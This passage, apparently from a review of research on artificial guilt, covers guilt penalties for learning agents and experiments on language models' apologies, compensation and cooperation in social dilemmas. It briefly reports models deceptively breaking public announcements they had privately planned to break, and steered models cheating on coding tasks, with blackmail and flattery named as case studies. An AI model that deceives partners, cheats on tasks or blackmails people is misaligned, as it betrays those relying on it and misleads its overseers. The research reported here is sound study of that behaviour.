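Another approach is to train a model on examples of moral choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish player and a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. These examples specify the desired choice from the start, whereas a penalty affects the model only after it defects.

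### Exploitation by agents without the penalty

Guilty learners, like guilt-prone agents in the evolutionary models, can be exploited. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because the agents cooperated reliably in Cleanup only when enough of the group was guilty. The expectation-based penalty creates a similar risk. In the stag hunt above, a guilty agent will hunt the stag alone and get nothing if it thinks its partner expects enough. The experiments mostly paired guilty agents with each other, which makes this weakness harder to see.

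*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints can encourage language models to cooperate but may also leave them more open to exploitation by selfish agents.

Training agents without any social motive also works poorly. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made language models that initially tended to cooperate more opportunistic, and able to exploit even advanced models. The researchers instead used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for other agents' learning. Models trained this way earned more together in three two-player dilemmas and still resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

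This is a strong alternative to a guilt penalty because it addresses exploitation without requiring an agent to value anything but its own reward. However, its success depends on how the other agents respond, whereas a guilt penalty can discourage defection even against a partner that will never be able to respond.

### Mistakes about other agents

The expectation-based agents knew each other's payoffs, and after each game they learned whether their partner had behaved cooperatively. An agent outside such an experiment would have to infer both. If it overestimates what a partner expects, it may make needless sacrifices, and if it underestimates, the guilt penalty may be too small to stop it from defecting.

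The way these agents update their beliefs could also weaken their guilt. An agent that keeps defecting comes to think that its partner expects it to defect. Suppose the agent believes that its partner is 80% likely to cooperate and that the partner puts the agent's own chance of cooperating at 80%. In the stag hunt above, the partner then expects 31.2 points. If repeated defection lowers the partner's supposed estimate to 20%, its expected payoff falls to 10.8, and the penalty for leaving it with nothing falls to about a third of its original size. An agent could therefore reduce its guilt by becoming known as unreliable. People may do this too, though few would consider it a good reason to feel less guilty.

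Penalties based on inequality require an agent to know how well the others are doing. In Cleanup and Harvest, the guilty agents could see everyone's recent rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this access in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Their agents learn what gives them a reward, watch what happens to others, and estimate what they themselves would have earned in the same position.

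These estimates were often good enough. In a version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using them produced more than agents that could see true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. The estimates worked less well in a version of Harvest, where agents that could see true rewards had the highest total return, though nearly all of the extra return went to one agent.

The method assumes that other agents value the same things as the observer. An agent that gets no reward from apples would estimate no harm from eating the last one in front of an agent that needs it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that when rewards differ, the method estimates what the observer would get in the other's place, not what the other actually gets. People often make the same mistake, but they can correct it by asking.

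### Choosing the size of the penalty

Researchers have to choose how large an agent's guilt penalty should be. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and used those that gave the strongest results. Tennant and colleagues set their penalty at 5 points, close to the largest payoff in the game, and found that smaller values gave similar results overall. These are reasonable ways to test whether a penalty can produce cooperation, but they do not show that a realistic amount of guilt would do so.

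The stag hunt agents' θ of 200 is far above the human average, which the Dutch study described earlier estimated at about 0.4 to 0.8. In the agents' game, however much the partner expects, θ has to be above 2 for hunting the stag to be the better choice whatever the partner does, so average human levels of guilt would not be enough.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to base the size of the penalty on human data. They used an experiment in which 40 people chose between safe payments and risky lotteries, sometimes for themselves and a partner. They estimated how much more a person's happiness fell after a partner's bad outcome when that person, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used the result, 1.118, as the penalty for each point by which a partner's payout fell short of the lottery's average.

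They then trained agents with four different penalties and measured how often each chose the safe option:

| Penalty per point of shortfall | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

The agents whose penalty was estimated from human data behaved most like humans, but this is weak evidence that the method found the right value. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16. Each condition used a single training run, so the gap between 40% and 46% is hard to interpret. The experiment also included no agents with a penalty larger than 1.118. Mehta and Shah recognize that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption.

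The estimate and the penalty are also in different units. The estimate is in points on a happiness scale for each bad outcome, while the penalty is in game points for each point the partner falls short. Converting between them would require knowing how much happiness people get from a game point they earn themselves, so the close match with human choices may be a coincidence. Choosing the safe option is also not the same as cooperating, since a person might choose it only because they dislike risk.

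### Whether the penalty is guilt

Adding a fixed penalty is mathematically the same as changing the game's payoffs. An agent that loses 2.5 points of reward for exploiting a cooperator learns exactly as it would in a game where exploiting a cooperator gave it 2.5 points instead of 5. An observer could not tell from its behavior whether the designer had called the penalty guilt, a fine or a tax.

A fixed table of payoffs cannot represent the expectation-based penalty, because the same action with the same outcome can have different penalties depending on what the agent thinks its partner expected. This penalty gives "guilt" the more specific meaning that economists use when they study guilt aversion. Neither the penalty nor economists' models of people require anyone to feel anything, but with people, researchers can compare choices with reported feelings and with behavior after doing harm.

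A desire to repair harm would be better evidence that a penalty works like guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty for defecting on a cooperator gives the agent no reason to compensate the victim, since doing so would not reduce the penalty. A penalty for being ahead comes closer to guilt, because an agent in Cleanup keeps losing reward until its lead fades or the others catch up, and it can speed this up by cleaning. Hughes and colleagues also placed pairs of agents in separate rooms and gave one of them all the apples. Agents with this penalty sometimes pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to the other room, although this could only reduce their own points.

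But these agents had not done anything wrong, because they started with all the apples. An agent that dislikes being ahead will give to someone it has never harmed, and will not compensate a victim who is still better off than it is. To behave more like a guilty person, an agent would need a penalty that depends on whether it caused the harm and that it can reduce by making amends. The evolutionary agents that count their wrongs already have part of this structure. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) suggests designing guilt into future artificial moral agents.

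## Apology and cooperation among language-model agents

The learning agents in the previous section had a guilt penalty built into their reward. Most language models have had no such training, yet they apologize readily, probably because they learned from text in which people apologize. Guilt encourages people to apologize, repair the damage at their own expense and cooperate next time. A language model could do any one of these without the others, so an apology alone is weak evidence that it acts as if defection carried a penalty.

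### Apologizing for an assigned defection

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 in a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalty points, so lower scores are better. In the standard version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

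The researchers told two copies of the same model the outcome of a first round they had not actually played, for example that one had defected and the other had cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. The copies then saw each other's messages and reasons and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. Of the 8,640 pairs, 7,680 also received one earlier round of history, including who had apologized after it.

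Assigning the outcome puts every model in the same situation, but a model that is told it defected never had to decide whether the gain was worth it. The experiment can therefore show behavior that resembles a response to experienced guilt, but not whether anticipated guilt would have prevented the defection.

A guilty player should apologize more often after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. The first column of figures below shows this difference, in percentage points, for models with one round of history. The other columns show how often each copy cooperated after the copy that had defected on a cooperator apologized. These columns combine results with and without history.

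| Model | Difference in apology rate | Defector cooperated next | Exploited partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized after almost all their own defections, including mutual ones, and rarely at other times. Claude was less consistent. Without a history of an earlier round, it apologized in 17 of 30 cases in which it had exploited a cooperating partner and in 6 of 30 cases in which its partner had exploited it. With that history, it apologized for exploiting its partner about 70% of the time if both copies had apologized in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. Claude's apologies seem to depend partly on whether its partner apologizes too, not just on who did the harm.

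Mistral apologized slightly more often as the victim than as the wrongdoer. When given no history, it apologized every time in both roles. These apologies look more like a habit of smoothing things over than an admission of fault.

### Cooperation after an apology

Claude's apologies for its own defections were a fairly good sign that it would cooperate next. After exploiting a partner, it cooperated 73% of the time if it apologized and 41% if it did not. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49% of the time when it apologized and 94% when it did not.

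GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized for their defections so consistently that there are almost no defections without an apology for comparison. Their behavior still resembles repair, because after one copy had exploited the other, the defector was much more likely than the victim to cooperate on the next move. Copying the partner's last move would also produce this difference, but agents that did so would keep defecting after mutual defection, and both models almost always cooperated in that situation.

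Even so, this cooperation need not reflect an internal cost. The prompt described the game as repeated, so even a selfish player had a reason to make peace. The models also chose when to apologize, so whatever led Claude to apologize may also have led it to cooperate. To find out whether apologizing itself changes a model's behavior, researchers would have to assign apologies at random.

The reasons the models gave did not reliably predict what followed. When a model had exploited its partner and gave repairing trust as its reason, both copies then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's. Nearly half of Mistral's games with that reason ended in mutual defection.

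Some of these failures look like confusion about the game. In one message after mutual cooperation, Claude proposed that both copies "cooperate" by choosing the defecting option to reduce their penalties, which would have raised them. Defection was always called Option A, so the results don't show whether a model decided to defect, misread the labels or preferred one of them. Swapping the labels would be a useful check, especially since a swap disrupted the behavior of the model that Tennant and colleagues had trained with moral penalties.

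### Paying compensation

In another 480 games without history, a model that apologized could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. These are the results when it had defected on a cooperator:

| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 |
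| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 |

No model paid after it had cooperated, so payment was more closely tied to wrongdoing than apology was. But a payment of 5 points leaves both players with 5, so a dislike of being ahead could explain the payments as well as guilt could. Only Mistral paid after mutual defection, when neither copy was ahead. If both copies pay the same amount in that case, the payments cancel out.

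Gemini's results suggest that payment can make an apology more persuasive. In 22 games, Gemini apologized for exploiting its partner but paid nothing. It always cooperated next, but the partner defected in 18 of those games. All eight partners that received a payment cooperated. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so its paid apologies may have differed in other ways.

The comparison for GPT-5.5 depends less on the model's own choices, because the researchers decided when compensation was available. After an apology, exploited copies of GPT-5.5 cooperated about 66% of the time when compensation was unavailable and in 58 of 60 cases when it was available. But the first figure comes mostly from games with history, so the availability of compensation was not the only difference.

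Payment did not have the same success with the other two models. Claude's games ended in mutual cooperation less often when it paid (3 of 14) than when it only apologized (9 of 16). Mistral cooperated in 18 of the 30 games in which it paid for exploiting its partner, but the partner cooperated in just one. When Mistral was the victim, it apologized, paid nothing and then defected in all 30 games, even though its partner cooperated in 21 of them.

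It is also doubtful that these payments were costly in the way the evolutionary models require. They changed the scores shown to the language models before their final choice, and then the experiment ended. Rosenstock's question about what could count as a verifiable cost for an AI system applies here, since losing points that have no later effect may not be a cost to a language model.

### Cooperation as a default

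This experiment paired each model only with a copy of itself. Two copies that follow the same fixed pattern of moves can appear to respond to each other, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a model would treat a different partner.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for such habits in five other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In their game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's remaining savings. When the risk is zero, contributions are wasted because they help nobody.

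Four of the five models contributed anyway. Keeping the money harms no one, so guilt about harming others cannot explain this. A fixed guilt penalty for every failure to contribute could explain it, but most models contributed less when the prompt stated that only their own payoff mattered. More likely, the models had a habit of doing what the situation seemed to call for. Several models also correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but hardly changed their contributions.

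The models were not much more responsive to their partners. Even when the other five players were scripted never to contribute, so that the group could not reach its target, no model consistently stopped contributing. People who feel guilty only about exploiting cooperators would have no reason to keep contributing.

The last round of a repeated game is a better test for an internal penalty on defection, because the partner can no longer retaliate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. In the last round, their behavior ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, depending on the model. Defecting only at the end suggests that earlier cooperation depended on future rounds. A guilt-like penalty would produce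 continued cooperation, but so would a default tendency to cooperate.

### Broken announcements

A model averse to breaking its word should avoid announcing one action while planning another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement, and then acted. Groups consisted of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or a mixture of these models.

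How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. These are the lowest and highest rates for groups of a single model:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 99% |

Where broken announcements were most common, the agents had privately planned more than 90% of them in advance. A steady cost of breaking one's word, like the one Vanberg's experiment suggests many people feel, would not easily produce such a range. The comparison with people is loose, however, because these agents had to announce something in every round, whereas Vanberg's participants chose whether to promise. The researchers also asked the agents separately what they intended to do and what they planned to announce, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

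An agent that breaks its announcement is being dishonest, but it may still be cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements in this game. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points a round. Llama did the reverse and earned almost 3.

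Some models became more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The agents saw everyone's payoffs after each round, so they may have learned that deception did not increase their own. Remorse could also explain the improvement, but the experiment does not distinguish it from learning.

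In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### Testing for guilt aversion

To test a language model for guilt aversion, researchers would tell it what its partner expects and vary that expectation while keeping the payoffs the same, as Ellingsen and colleagues did with people.

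*LLM economicus?* (2024) measured a different kind of guilt, the dislike of being ahead of others. It fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model to language models' choices in the ultimatum game and found that they had a higher "guilt" parameter (β) than people and a lower envy parameter. But a generous offer in that game may just be a way to avoid rejection, and the language models tested are now long out of date.

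Asking models about their beliefs may not be a good substitute for telling them what a partner expects. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained versions of the model Qwen3-32B on documents that described users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative. In a trust game, both versions were shown that a user had repaid ten earlier partners well. Both predicted that they would get about $15 back if they sent their full $10, but the version trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent $3.70. If models that state similar beliefs about a partner's behavior can act this differently, their stated second-order beliefs (beliefs about what the partner expects of them) may also be a poor guide to their choices.

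### Inducing emotions

Researchers can also try to create something like an emotion in a model and see whether its choices change. One method is activation steering, in which they find a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept and strengthen or weaken it while the model is writing.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns for 171 emotion words, including "guilty", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did this by having the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion and averaging its internal activity. The guilty pattern was active when, for example, a user described forgetting their mother's birthday. The guilt in that example is the user's, and the researchers found that such patterns represent any character's emotions, not only the assistant's.

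These patterns can affect behavior. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers weakened the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. The model's text sometimes showed no sign of desperation. The case studies of steering cover blackmail, cheating and flattery, so a natural next test would be to strengthen the "guilty" pattern during a prisoner's dilemma. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

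Steering has changed models' choices in social dilemmas, but with emotions other than guilt. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) induced six emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, in small models. The models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma and other games shifted, but often erratically and sometimes in the opposite direction from people's. Steering can also increase cooperation without involving an emotion. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), steering with a pattern derived from the dictator game raised the average investment in a trust game from 16% of the model's money to 43%, and reversing the pattern lowered it to 3%.

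A partner's displayed emotions also affect cooperation. De Melo and colleagues showed models a picture of their partner's face after each round. Some partners looked regretful after exploiting the model and joyful after mutual cooperation, while others did the reverse. Three older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated 55% of the time with the first kind of partner and 44% with the second. Because regret and joy changed together, the contribution of regret alone is unclear. Newer models relied more on the partner's actions and reputation.

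*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that steering can change a model's words more than its actions. Sun and Zhang told a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, that it had caused another player to lose $100, then asked how much it would pay in reparations. Strong steering toward altruism tripled the altruism score that another language model gave its responses, but increased the payment by only half. In a trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed the model, steering toward forgiveness made it write more about rebuilding trust but choose less forgivingly. It favored sending small sums, around $30 out of $100, as a cautious first step.
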